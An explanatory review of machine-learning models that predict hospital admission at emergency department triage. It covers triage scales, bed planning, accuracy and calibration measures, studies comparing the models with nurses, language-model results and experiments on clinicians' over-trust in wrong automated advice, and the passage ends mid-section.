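# Machine-learning predictions of emergency department admission and discharge: triage support, over-trust and undetected failure

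## How an admission prediction is meant to change decisions in the emergency department

An admission prediction model is a computer program that estimates, soon after a patient reaches an emergency department, how likely the visit is to end in a hospital stay. Clinicians call the way a visit ends its disposition, which for most patients is either admission to a ward or discharge home. Doctors usually decide the disposition hours after arrival, once they have examined the patient and seen test results, while the model uses only the information available when the patient arrives. Hospitals want this early estimate mainly because their emergency departments are crowded, and much of the crowding comes from patients who have finished their emergency care and are waiting for a ward bed.

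An admission prediction is useful only if someone acts on it, but acting on it creates the risk that clinicians will follow a wrong prediction or that the model will fail without anyone noticing. Several people make decisions between a patient's arrival and their transfer to a ward, and the harm from either problem depends on which decision the prediction informs.

### From the front door to a ward bed

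When a 74-year-old woman arrives by ambulance, short of breath, a triage nurse first assesses how urgently she needs care. This assessment, called triage, leaves the diagnosis and the question of a hospital stay for later. Nearly all US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five acuity levels from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four steps. First, a patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention gets level 1. Second, a patient who is at high risk of deteriorating, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress gets level 2. Third, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous drugs, each remaining patient will need before a disposition (such as admission or discharge) is reached. Patients who need none get level 5, those who need one get level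 4, and those who need more get level 3. Fourth, the nurse checks the vital signs. If the woman is alert and comfortable but will need blood tests and a chest X-ray, she starts at level 3. If she is also breathing 24 times a minute, above the adult limit of 20, the nurse has to consider raising her to level 2.

The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales also sort patients by urgency but, unlike the Emergency Severity Index, they set a time within which a doctor should see patients at each level.

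Acuity is a poor guide to disposition. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need level 1 care and still go home the same day, and the Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to ignore the likelihood of discharge when they assign an acuity level. Level 3 includes many patients who go home and many who do not. In *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, Brown, Marostica and Martini (2026) give this as a reason for a separate model, because the scale exists to prioritise care and its five levels are too coarse to predict who will stay.

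A doctor then examines the woman, orders tests and decides. At the Boston teaching hospital described in *Friction by Definition* (Kanjee, Beltran and colleagues, 2021), the supervising emergency physician makes the final decision on disposition. The inpatient doctor who will take over can query it through an alert on a shared dashboard, sometimes because the patient may not need admission. Emergency physicians there also admit people who are clinically stable but unsafe at home, or who need intensive teaching before they can manage their own treatment. A doctor who has inherited a roomful of waiting patients finds it hard to overturn a colleague's admission request, even when the patient has improved. This difficulty matters for any tool that introduces the idea of admission earlier.

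If the doctor admits her, she is then boarding, which means waiting in the emergency department for a place on a ward. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), in its policy statement *Definition of Boarded Patient* (2011), counts boarding from the decision to admit. Chen, Argon and colleagues (2022), in *Using Hospital Admission Predictions at Triage for Improving Patient Length of Stay*, split the wait into two parts. First, a suitable bed has to come free. Then the hospital has to prepare the transfer by choosing a specific bed and care team and finishing everything the move requires.

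Even a fairly standardised version of this process leaves room for judgement. *Patterns in Duration of Emergency Department Boarding and Variation by Sociodemographic Factors* (Prucnal, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes a large academic hospital where admitting staff match patients to beds by time waited, type of ward, need for isolation and, in shared rooms, gender. An emergency nurse can raise a patient's priority, for example if the patient has dementia and risks delirium. The doctor who signs the order chooses between two kinds of ward team, one of which has shorter waits. Once the bed is ready, the doctor and the nurse each hand over to their counterparts, and a coordinator assigns transport only after both handovers.

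Long waits are common. In 17 US health systems, 53.6 per cent of patients admitted to general medical services boarded for at least four hours, according to HealthDay's *ED Boarding Time Varies Considerably Across Hospitals* (2026). Boarders occupy treatment spaces and staff time that new arrivals need, and ACEP links boarding to ambulance refusals and to patients lying on corridor trolleys for hours or days. Hospitals will soon also have a financial reason to reduce boarding. The University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Waiting for a bed, but not for care* reports that federal reporting of emergency department data will begin in January 2027 and that some measures will affect Medicare payments by 2030.

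### What the model takes in and gives out

An admission model is built by a learning algorithm that finds which combinations of facts at arrival went with admission in past visits. The model then applies those patterns to new patients. Its inputs are mostly things the triage nurse already records. Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, use age, sex, means of arrival, acuity level, main complaint, vital signs, chronic illnesses, time of arrival, the number of other arrivals in the past hour, and earlier emergency visits and hospital stays. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, add the free text of the triage note. A language model makes a separate prediction from that text, and the system averages the two predictions.

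The model outputs an admission score, a probability between 0 and 1. If our patient scores 0.62, then about 62 of every 100 patients like her should be admitted, provided the model is sound. Studies define "admitted" differently, so the definition needs checking each time. Brown and colleagues count a stay under observation as an admission, while Nover and colleagues exclude observation stays but include transfers to another hospital. Whatever the definition, the score predicts what doctors will probably do, because the model learned from records of past practice.

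Predicting admission is different from predicting urgency, deterioration or death, though models for these often use the same triage data. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019), for instance, covers critical care and mortality as well as hospitalisation. Even in ordinary cases, a patient's chance of admission may not match their immediate danger. An old man with a broken hip is almost certain to be admitted but may be in little danger over the next hour. A patient with a severe allergic reaction could die within minutes, yet has a good chance of going home the same day.

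### Measuring whether the scores are any good

The hospital turns a score into a yes or no by picking a threshold and flagging every patient who scores above it as a likely admission. In an invented example, a department sees 1,000 patients and admits 200. The model flags 180 patients, of whom 120 are admitted. Its sensitivity, the share of admitted patients it flags, is 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are admitted, is 120 out of 180, or 67 per cent.

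Raising the threshold increases positive predictive value but lowers sensitivity. If the model flags 80 people and is right about 70, positive predictive value rises to 88 per cent and sensitivity falls to 35 per cent. Positive predictive value also depends on the share of patients a department admits. At a hospital that admits 100 patients in 1,000, fewer than half of the flags at the first threshold would be right, assuming the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among people who go home.

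The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss serious errors in their values. If every score were halved, the AUC would not change, but a threshold of 0.7 would flag nobody. Halving the scores would break the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 in 100 patients who score 0.3 are admitted.

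### Four routes from score to action

The most developed proposal is to request a bed earlier. Normally the search for a bed begins after the doctors have finished their assessment and an inpatient team has accepted the patient. Chen and colleagues propose requesting the bed at triage for patients with a high enough score, so that the ward can prepare while the emergency team treats them. If no bed is free, the request at least joins the queue sooner. In *The Sydney triage to admission risk tool (START) to improve patient flow*, Ebker-White, Bein and colleagues (2019) add a review by a senior emergency doctor, who briefly sees each patient with a high score and decides whether to admit them and under which specialty. A senior nurse then tells the bed managers. Neither arrangement creates beds, and Ebker-White and colleagues concede that when the hospital is full, there will often be no suitable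 bed however early the notice comes.

When a prediction prompts an early bed request, a false high score wastes the ward's preparation. At worst, it holds a bed for someone who goes home while, as Nover and colleagues warn, patients already admitted keep waiting in the emergency department. Over time, ward staff who see requests fall through may also stop hurrying for new ones, which would undo the benefit of the correct requests. A false low score does much less harm, because the patient gets the same assessment and wait that she would have had without the model. Dave and colleagues explicitly say that a missed admission here is a lost chance to prepare and does not lead to an unsafe discharge.

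Those two consequences should set the threshold. Let B be the benefit of an early request for a patient who is admitted, C the harm of one for a patient who is not, and p the admission score. A request is worth making when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C). If a false request does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 0.75. The formula holds only if the scores are calibrated, and B and C change through the day, which is why Chen and colleagues also develop a threshold that moves with the number of patients in the department. A hospital can also reduce C by sending a warning instead of reserving a bed. *Minimizing ED Waiting Times and Improving Patient Flow and Experience of Care* describes a department whose staff did this without a model, by marking likely admissions on the electronic tracking board, where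 ward nurses, housekeeping and transport could see them.

A department can also use the scores to rank patients for a triage team, which usually includes a senior doctor who cannot see everybody. A score that is too high takes up some of that doctor's time and moves another patient down the list, while a score that is too low means the patient is reviewed later or not at all. These errors do little harm if the list only guides planning, but if staff come to treat it as the order in which to examine people, a sick patient with a low score waits longer for treatment. The top of the list may also be the wrong place to start, because a patient who scores 0.97 will probably be admitted whatever the senior doctor thinks. An early review seems more likely to change the outcome for patients in the middle.

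Helping the nurse assign an acuity level is a riskier use. Level 3 is so broad that a high score might prompt a second look at a patient who belongs in level 2. But a falsely high score moves a patient up the queue and makes others wait longer, while a falsely low one can harm a deteriorating patient by leaving them in the waiting room. Even an accurate score can mislead, because a patient with an allergic reaction may have a low chance of admission but need adrenaline at once. The Emergency Nurses Association wants the level to reflect only the patient's current risk and objects when colleagues press nurses to adjust it for crowding. A similar objection can be made to using an admission score.

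The last route is reassurance that a patient can go home. *Real-Time Performance of a Machine-Learning Model for Admission Prediction* describes a Mayo Clinic model, built to address crowding during the COVID-19 pandemic, that was meant to identify patients who clearly needed admission and those whom doctors could probably treat safely as outpatients. A falsely high score leads to an unnecessary admission, or to extra tests and hours in the department. A falsely low score can lead a doctor to send home someone who needed to stay. Suppose our breathless patient has a clot in her lung and the model scores her at 0.05. If the score is used only for early bed requests, she may wait longer for a bed, but if it persuades a doctor to discharge her, she could die. Even an accurate low score is weaker reassurance than it looks, because it reflects how often doctors send such patients home, not how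 well those patients do afterwards.

### Over-trust and silent failure

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In the first, a clinician acts on wrong advice. For example, a doctor who was about to scan a man with back pain for a ruptured aorta sees a score of 0.06, cancels the scan and sends him home. In the second, a clinician misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a nurse used to alerts for the sickest arrivals does not go back to a feverish woman in the waiting room because no alert has appeared, and the woman's sepsis goes unrecognised. The opposite fault, under-reliance, is ignoring correct advice, and a department where clinicians do this gets no benefit from even an excellent model.

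A silent failure occurs when the model loses accuracy or its data supply breaks, but plausible scores keep appearing and no alarm goes off. If a software update stopped vital signs from reaching the model, many models would keep producing scores. The best-performing model of Dave and colleagues accepts blanks by design because nurses often skip measurements on patients who look well, so a missing value carries information. After the update, such a model could receive the same blanks for a patient with a racing pulse and low oxygen as for a patient the nurse saw no need to measure. The sick patient might score 0.2 instead of 0.7, and 0.2 would not look odd on the screen.

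## How accurately models predict admission: studies on records and on live patients

Nearly all the evidence on how well admission models predict comes from records of past visits. Researchers give the model only what staff knew at triage and compare its scores with whether each patient was admitted or discharged. They train the model on some of the visits and test it on the rest, and the way they divide the visits affects the result. If they divide them at random, the test patients saw the same doctors in the same months as the training patients, which makes prediction easier than it will be in use. Testing on a later year is harder, and scoring patients as they arrive is harder still, because parts of the record are blank or wrong at that point.

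### From 2018 to the current range

Models could already rank patients well in 2018 on the easiest of these tests. Hong, Haimovich and Taylor (2018), in *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning*, used 560,486 adult visits to three US emergency departments, about 30 per cent of which ended in admission, and held back a random tenth for testing. Their best model had an AUC of 0.87 with triage information alone, 0.87 with only the patient's history and demographic details, and 0.92 with both. At a specificity of 85 per cent, meaning that the model correctly left 85 per cent of discharged patients unflagged, adding history to the triage data raised sensitivity from 69 to 83 per cent.

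The choice of algorithm mattered less. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, did almost as well on the triage data as XGBoost, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Training on more visits did not help much either, because every method reached its best performance with half of the training data or less. The limit on these models was the information available about each patient.

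Published scores have hardly risen since then. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage published between 2010 and 2025, in which the models for admission or disposition had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.93. The reviewers did not average these figures because the studies differed too much. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, another 2026 review, also rejects direct comparisons between studies with different populations, outcomes and testing methods.

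The definition of admission alone can substantially change a model's measured performance. Nover and colleagues cite a review in which counting observation and short stays as admissions raised an AUC from 0.86 to 0.93. The definition also changes how common admission is. In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, which counts observation stays, 32 per cent of visits across three sites ended in admission, compared with 17.5 per cent at Mount Sinai in New York, where Nover and colleagues exclude them. Two models whose AUCs differ by 0.03 may therefore be equally good if their studies define admission differently.

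Ashour and El-Banna found two common weaknesses that matter more than the spread in results. Many studies report little about calibration, which a hospital needs in order to choose a sensible threshold. Many also lack external validation, a test at a hospital that supplied none of the model's training data.

Dave and colleagues examined both ranking and calibration in 526,145 adult visits to two Montreal hospitals between 2015 and 2022. Their best model had an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 67 per cent and a specificity of 86 per cent. Performance stayed stable when they trained on data up to 2020 and tested on data from 2022. They excluded 103,102 visits, about one in six, that ended in neither admission nor discharge. About half of those patients left before seeing a doctor. A model used at triage would have to score such patients too, because nobody knows then who will leave. However, the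 results also held under other definitions of the outcome.

Of 1,000 Montreal patients, 174 were admitted. At those percentages, the model would flag about 117 of them, along with about 116 patients who went home. If these figures belong to the study's default threshold of 0.5, the predicted probabilities were too high, because with a calibrated model clearly more than half of the patients above that threshold would be admitted. Raising the threshold to between 0.70 and 0.75 improved positive predictive value, and the patients who were no longer flagged were not disproportionately old or urgent.

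### How much earlier a model could decide

A model can also revise its score as the visit goes on. Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department*, replayed old visits to St. Antonius Hospital in the Netherlands and recalculated each patient's score every ten minutes for up to three hours. They treated the first score above 50 per cent as a final decision to admit, then compared its timing with the doctor's. Doctors took a median of 131 minutes to decide to admit a patient. The model took 20 minutes for the patients it flagged correctly, a median saving of 111 minutes.

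The 111 minutes is best read as an upper limit on what the hospital could gain, since nobody requested a bed any earlier and the figure leaves out wrong flags and the preparation they would have wasted. Across the 47,307 visits that Van Der Haas and colleagues break down by age group, the model flagged 457 patients in every 1,000, and 145 of those did not need a ward bed. The rules did not allow the model to withdraw a flag, so its early mistakes stood. In neurology, wrongly flagged patients made up 31 per cent of all arrivals. Among patients aged 18 to 27, the model was no more accurate than assuming everyone would go home.

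The inputs that most influenced the predictions were orders for blood tests, including blood cultures, which doctors use to look for infection in the bloodstream. A doctor who orders blood cultures already suspects that the patient is seriously ill, so the model's prediction partly reflects a judgement that the doctor has begun to form but has not yet recorded. Showing the score to that doctor would add little, though sending it to a bed manager might still help.

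### Nurses and a model on the same patients

Hospitals could also get early predictions by asking triage nurses. Nover and colleagues compared nurses' predictions with a model's at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in September and October 2024. At the end of each triage, the nurse recorded whether they expected the patient to be admitted, yes or no. The 574 nurses, all with at least a year of emergency experience, made predictions for 46,912 visits. The model was trained on visits from 2019 to 2023, so its training data included none of the test visits. Clinicians did not act on its scores.

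The model's AUC was 0.894. A nurse's yes-or-no prediction has no adjustable threshold, so the fairest way to compare the two is by counting patients. The table gives the results per 1,000 visits, of which about 194 ended in admission. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Who predicts | Flagged | Flagged and admitted | Flagged, not admitted | Admitted, not flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
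| Triage nurses | 242 | 126 | 116 | 68 | 81.6% |
| Model, threshold 0.10 | 525 | 183 | 342 | 11 | 64.7% |
| Model, threshold 0.30 | 227 | 138 | 89 | 57 | 85.4% |
| Model, threshold 0.50 | 114 | 88 | 26 | 106 | 86.7% |
| Model, threshold 0.70 | 47 | 41 | 5 | 153 | 84.1% |
| Discharge predicted for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 194 | 80.6% |

At a threshold of 0.30, the model correctly predicted 12 more admissions than the nurses and wrongly flagged 27 fewer patients. It therefore did better regardless of which type of error a hospital considers worse. If the threshold were lowered until the model wrongly flagged as many patients as the nurses did, it would identify roughly 75 per cent of admissions, compared with the nurses' 65 per cent.

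Accuracy is a poor guide to how well each method identifies admissions. Predicting discharge for everyone is correct for 80.6 per cent of patients but finds no admissions. The nurses found 126, yet their accuracy is only one percentage point higher. The threshold of 0.10 has the lowest accuracy but catches 94 per cent of admissions.

In *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025), nurses at a community hospital in Ontario correctly predicted whether the patient would be admitted in 85.8 per cent of 134,891 visits, but they identified only 37 per cent of the admissions. Because only 13.7 per cent of the visits counted as admissions, always predicting discharge would have been right slightly more often, in 86.3 per cent of visits.

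Those nurses had no special training in predicting admissions. They made their predictions over five years of ordinary work, so that discharge planners and therapists could see likely admissions early. Their sensitivity peaked at 53 per cent near the start and later fell as low as 28 per cent. Individual nurses' sensitivity ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The Mount Sinai nurses knew about the study and took part for only two months, which may have kept them attentive. The two hospital systems differ in too many other ways for the gap between their nurses to prove this, but nurses on an ordinary shift could be less accurate than those the model was compared with in New York.

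The model predicts admission better than the nurses do, but that does not make it good enough to reserve beds. If a false bed request does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model at a threshold of 0.30 produces a net gain of 49 per 1,000 visits (138 correct flags minus 89 false ones), compared with 10 for the nurses. If a false request does three times as much harm, the model produces a net loss of 129, and the hospital would do better to ignore it. Raising the threshold to 0.70 restores a net gain of about 26, but the model then misses 153 of the 194 admissions. Nover and colleagues accept that bed planning would need a high positive predictive value, and they suggest staffing for an expected peak in admissions as a use that tolerates more errors.

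They also combined the two predictions by giving the nurse a vote alongside the model, whose threshold they set at 0.50. The combination was 86.2 per cent accurate, slightly below the model's 86.7 per cent alone. One likely reason is that the model already used much of what the nurse knew. Its inputs included the nurse's written note and the acuity level the nurse had assigned, which was among the strongest single predictors. The study therefore compared a nurse's quick yes or no with the output of a model given that nurse's assessment and the patient's history.

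The result is weaker evidence against combining nurses and models in other ways. A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how sure the nurse was, and Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did better than a scoring tool when they felt confident. Raw accuracy is also a crude measure of the combination, for the reasons shown in the table. A fairer trial would ask nurses for a probability and let the model learn how much weight to give it.

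Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes the work as one of the largest prospective evaluations of AI in emergency care. "Prospective" here means that the nurses made their predictions before anyone knew the outcome. Nover and colleagues did not test the model running in real time inside the hospitals' record system. A full shadow evaluation would score patients from the live data feed while hiding the scores from the staff who treat them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, the health system planned to test the model in live workflows next and to measure boarding times.

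### What the recorded disposition measures

All these studies judge the model against the disposition in the hospital record, which depends partly on things other than the patient's illness. Suppose a man of 80 with a mild chest infection arrives on a Tuesday when the wards have space, and the doctor admits him to be safe. The next Monday every bed is full, and the same doctor sends a similar man home with tablets and a clinic appointment. If a model gives both men a score of 0.6 and the threshold is lower than that, it predicts admission for both and is counted as right about the first and wrong about the second, although their needs were the same.

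The level of need at which a department admits people can also change over time. The Strategy Unit, a health-service analysis team in England, has tried to estimate that level from routine data. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Tracking hospital admission thresholds within emergency departments* (2026) describes the aim as understanding how need, admission decisions and available capacity are related in each department. If the level rises because beds are short, a model trained on earlier years will overestimate patients' chances of admission, even if patients are as ill as before.

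Some recorded decisions are also mistakes. For infants with bronchiolitis, a common chest infection, *Predicting Appropriate Admission of Bronchiolitis Patients in the Emergency Department* cites published estimates of up to 29 per cent for unnecessary admissions and 6 per cent for unsafe discharges. A follow-up study, *Predicting Appropriate Hospital Admission of Emergency Department Patients with Bronchiolitis*, criticises earlier models for assuming that every recorded decision was appropriate, and trains a model to predict the appropriate decision instead. This requires a definition of "appropriate", which is easier to write for one illness than for all emergency patients.

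Armstrong and colleagues made a rougher correction, counting a discharged patient as an admission if the patient came back within 30 days, for any reason, and then needed to stay. This hardly changed their results; sensitivity was 36.6 per cent with the correction and 38.9 per cent without it. The small difference gives some reassurance that missed admissions do not dominate the record, but the correction cannot detect patients who stayed in hospital without needing to.

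It is still debatable how much local custom affects predictions. Brown and colleagues cite research in which US hospitals admitted from 14 to 72 per cent of their emergency patients. In their own department in Phoenix, busy clinicians' admission rates ranged from 24 to 40 per cent. Yet adding the clinician's identity to the model barely changed its AUC, and Brown and colleagues conclude that the clinicians mostly saw different kinds of patient. This is good evidence that individual habits did not distort the ranking much there, but comparing doctors within a department cannot reveal a habit they all share.

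Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction across healthcare settings*, studied 288,962 visits to two children's hospitals, in Boston and Los Angeles, and a general hospital in Massachusetts. Models trained at the hospital where they would be used had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93. When the researchers moved a model to another hospital unchanged, its AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.85. Differences in patients' ages explain only part of this fall, since it also occurred between the two children's hospitals. The Boston model had an AUC of 0.85 in Los Angeles, and the Los Angeles model had an AUC of 0.62 in Boston. At a specificity of 90 per cent, the Los Angeles model identified 10 per cent of admissions in Boston, which is no better than chance.

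Earlier work by the same group showed that such models pick up patterns in local practice that are useful for prediction at one hospital but misleading at others. At one hospital, an order for a calcium test strongly predicted admission because staff included it in a standard set of tests for sicker patients. At another, children whose height was recorded were more likely to be admitted, because nurses measured height almost only before chemotherapy or in cases of severe eating disorders.

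Retraining on local data restored most of the lost accuracy. When Barak-Corren and colleagues kept the inputs chosen at one hospital but retrained the model's weights on another hospital's visits, AUCs recovered to between 0.87 and 0.92. They call this calibration, but it goes further than adjusting the probabilities, which would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. A model that relies on age and vital signs should transfer between hospitals better than one that relies on test orders. Brown and colleagues cite a 2022 study whose AUCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.85 across several departments. A hospital buying a model from elsewhere still has good reason to test it on its own patients first.

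### Adding up scores to forecast beds

Bed managers mainly need to know how many patients will need beds in the coming hours, and can find out which patients later. University College London Hospitals worked with its bed planners to develop a system that forecasts this number. The planners wanted estimates for the next four and eight hours at four set times a day.

The system first retrieves the current record of everyone in the emergency department and gives each patient an admission score. It picks one of twelve models for each patient based on how long they have been there, because patients who arrived three hours ago have test results that new arrivals lack. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.90. The system then combines the scores into a range of likely total admissions and adjusts for the chance that each admission will happen within the time window. Finally, it adds an estimate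 for patients who have not yet arrived but will need a bed before the window closes.

In the combining step, the expected number of admissions is the sum of all the p_i, where p_i is patient i's probability of admission. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i).

In an invented department with 40 patients, ten score 0.9, ten score 0.5 and twenty score 0.1. The expected total is 9 + 5 + 2 = 16 admissions. The variance is 0.9 + 2.5 + 1.8 = 5.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the total will fall between 12 and 20 on roughly 19 days in 20. A doctor who used the score to decide about each of the ten patients at 0.5 would be guessing, and would expect to be wrong about five of them. The bed manager needs to know only that about five of the ten will stay, because one patient's unexpected discharge offsets another's unexpected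 admission in the total.

In a test over 97 days before the pandemic took hold in Britain, the eight-hour forecast made at 4 pm missed the true number by an average of 4.0 admissions, or 17 per cent. A conventional forecast based on the previous six weeks missed by 6.5, or 32 per cent.

Errors cancel only when some scores are too high and others too low. If every score in the invented department were 0.1 too high, the forecast would be four admissions too high, but the AUC would not change. Changes that affect all patients at once are therefore the main danger for a forecast. On data from the pandemic, the system's average error rose to 30 per cent, against 33 per cent for the conventional method, so it lost most of its advantage.

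### Large language models

The models described so far are trained on a hospital's own past visits. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of general text, so researchers can give it a written description of a patient and get a prediction without any local training. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, used a public database of emergency visits to test several small, openly available models that run on a laptop. For predicting admission at triage, their own medical model had an AUC of 0.745, and the general model it was built on had an AUC of 0.756. XGBoost, trained on at most 1,000 visits from the same database, reached 0.809.

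The same medical model did at least as well as XGBoost at predicting death in hospital, with an AUC of 0.926 against 0.902. Lee and colleagues conclude that local training helps most with outcomes tied to how a hospital operates. This fits the problem with the label, since admission, unlike death, means different things in different hospitals. The language model's admission probabilities were also miscalibrated by 15 percentage points on average, until the researchers corrected them with local cases and cut the error to about 4 points.

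Language models may be more useful when combined with conventional models. In *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 study of 250 patients, a language model alone had an AUC of 0.79, and combining it with two conventional methods raised the AUC to 0.89. The predictions used findings gathered during the visit, which makes the task easier than prediction at triage. The language model leaned slightly towards admission. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* cites large evaluations in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, also overestimated the need for admission compared with emergency physicians.

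A study of acuity levels suggests a reason to distrust tests on finished records. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Kanhere and Narasimhan (2026) gave six language models conversations between nurses and patients a piece at a time, as a nurse would hear them. They measured agreement with the correct acuity level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.93, and the best model scored 0.295. The same models did much better on completed records. Most of the conversations were machine-written, and developers have since released stronger models, which may score higher.

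### What accuracy studies cannot show

Part of any high AUC comes from patients who are easy to tell apart. Nover and colleagues' counts by acuity level imply that acuity level alone would have an AUC of about 0.72 at Mount Sinai. The model's 0.894 is a large improvement, but it still averages over comparisons that any nurse could make, such as a patient with a stroke against one with a sprained wrist. Doctors hesitate over a much smaller group of patients, whose disposition a score is most likely to change. An overall AUC does not measure how well the model ranks that group.

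These studies also cannot establish that a low score is safe to rely on. At Mount Sinai, a threshold of 0.30 left 773 patients in 1,000 unflagged, and doctors admitted 57 of them, or about one in 14. At a threshold of 0.10, they admitted about one in 43 of the unflagged patients. Every missed admission counts equally in both figures, whether the patient had a clot in the lung or needed one night of intravenous antibiotics. To judge whether a low score should reassure doctors, researchers would also have to track what happened to the patients who went home.

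These studies also do not establish benefits to patients or to the flow of the department. Nover and colleagues did not measure bed use, staffing or cost, and Ashour and El-Banna warn that a good AUC does not establish better patient outcomes or readiness for use. Even when a bed is free, a prediction made two hours early has no effect on boarding unless staff contact the ward.

The doctors whose decisions supplied the labels also worked without seeing the scores. Once a hospital displays the scores, they can influence the decisions used to test them. If a doctor would have sent a man with chest pain home but admits him after seeing a score of 0.85, the prediction counts as correct whether or not he needed to be admitted.

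## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong: controlled experiments

Some of the admission scores a hospital displays will be wrong, and a nurse or doctor will have to notice. Records of past visits cannot show how often clinicians would catch these errors, so researchers run controlled experiments in which clinicians judge prepared cases with advice from a computer, some of it wrong.

No published experiment appears to have given triage nurses or emergency physicians deliberately wrong admission scores. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as spotting deterioration in intensive-care patients, reading mammograms and diagnosing breathlessness. How much of it applies to triage is debatable.

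### Telling agreement from deference

In the full version of the design, clinicians judge comparable cases with no advice, correct advice and wrong advice, and the researchers randomise who sees what. Suppose 100 doctors read a vignette (a short written case) about a man with chest pain who needs admission. With no advice, 70 would admit him, compared with 85 if a model recommends admission and 45 if it recommends discharge.

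The result with correct advice shows little about automation bias, because a doctor who worked through the case and agreed gives the same answer as one who copied the advice. When the advice is wrong, the doctor who worked through the case will probably still admit the man, while the one who copied the advice will send him home.

The apparent size of the bias then depends on the comparison. Fifty-five of the 100 doctors agreed with the wrong advice, but 30 would have sent the man home even if they had received no advice. Accuracy was 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, but 15 of those points are the benefit of correct advice. The other 25 points are the harm from wrong advice, which lowered accuracy from 70% to 45%. Researchers have published all these kinds of figures, but they can isolate the harm only if they also tested people without advice.

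### Nurses and a misleading percentage

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, ran the experiment that most resembles using an admission score, because their participants saw a predicted probability. They published it in June 2025, and the university's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) calls it one of the largest human experiments in its field.

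Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each person monitored ten patients remotely, using real past cases, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants always saw the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations on the data relevant to the patient's condition, both, or neither.

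In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe an experiment in which participants did well if they were more worried about patients who had emergencies than about those who did not. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the algorithm's help than without it when its predictions were at their best, but 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

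A loss of more than 100 per cent is possible because the measure is how well people told the two groups of patients apart. In an invented example, nurses working alone rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60 per cent improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent loss closes it, and a 120 per cent loss reverses it, leaving the nurses slightly more worried about the stable patients. At the bottom of the range, the participants would have done about as well by rating their concern at random.

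The algorithm struggled with some patients whom participants assessed easily on their own. But when participants saw a misleading percentage for those patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, losing the strengths that could have complemented the algorithm's. Morey and colleagues think the participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and that the number changed how they thought about the patient. They do not blame laziness or a conscious decision to defer to the computer. If they are right, telling staff to stay alert will not help much.

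Both sets of figures come from the extremes of the algorithm's performance, so they do not show its average effect. A hospital could still benefit overall if its model seldom misleads clinicians badly. Morey and colleagues object to relying on the average because many small gains can hide a rare and severe failure.

On their own, the annotations pushed participants in the same directions as the percentage, but less strongly. Adding them to the percentage did not significantly change the result, even though some of the annotated data contradicted the wrong prediction. Participants saw the prediction displayed as a solid red bar, which in Rayo's words "swept everything else away". A small number on a crowded tracking board might influence clinicians less, though nobody seems to have compared the two displays.

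### Experience and skill

The Ohio State experiment had too few licensed nurses to show whether experience protects people from following wrong advice. Earlier work on mammograms suggests that it offers some protection. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

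| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

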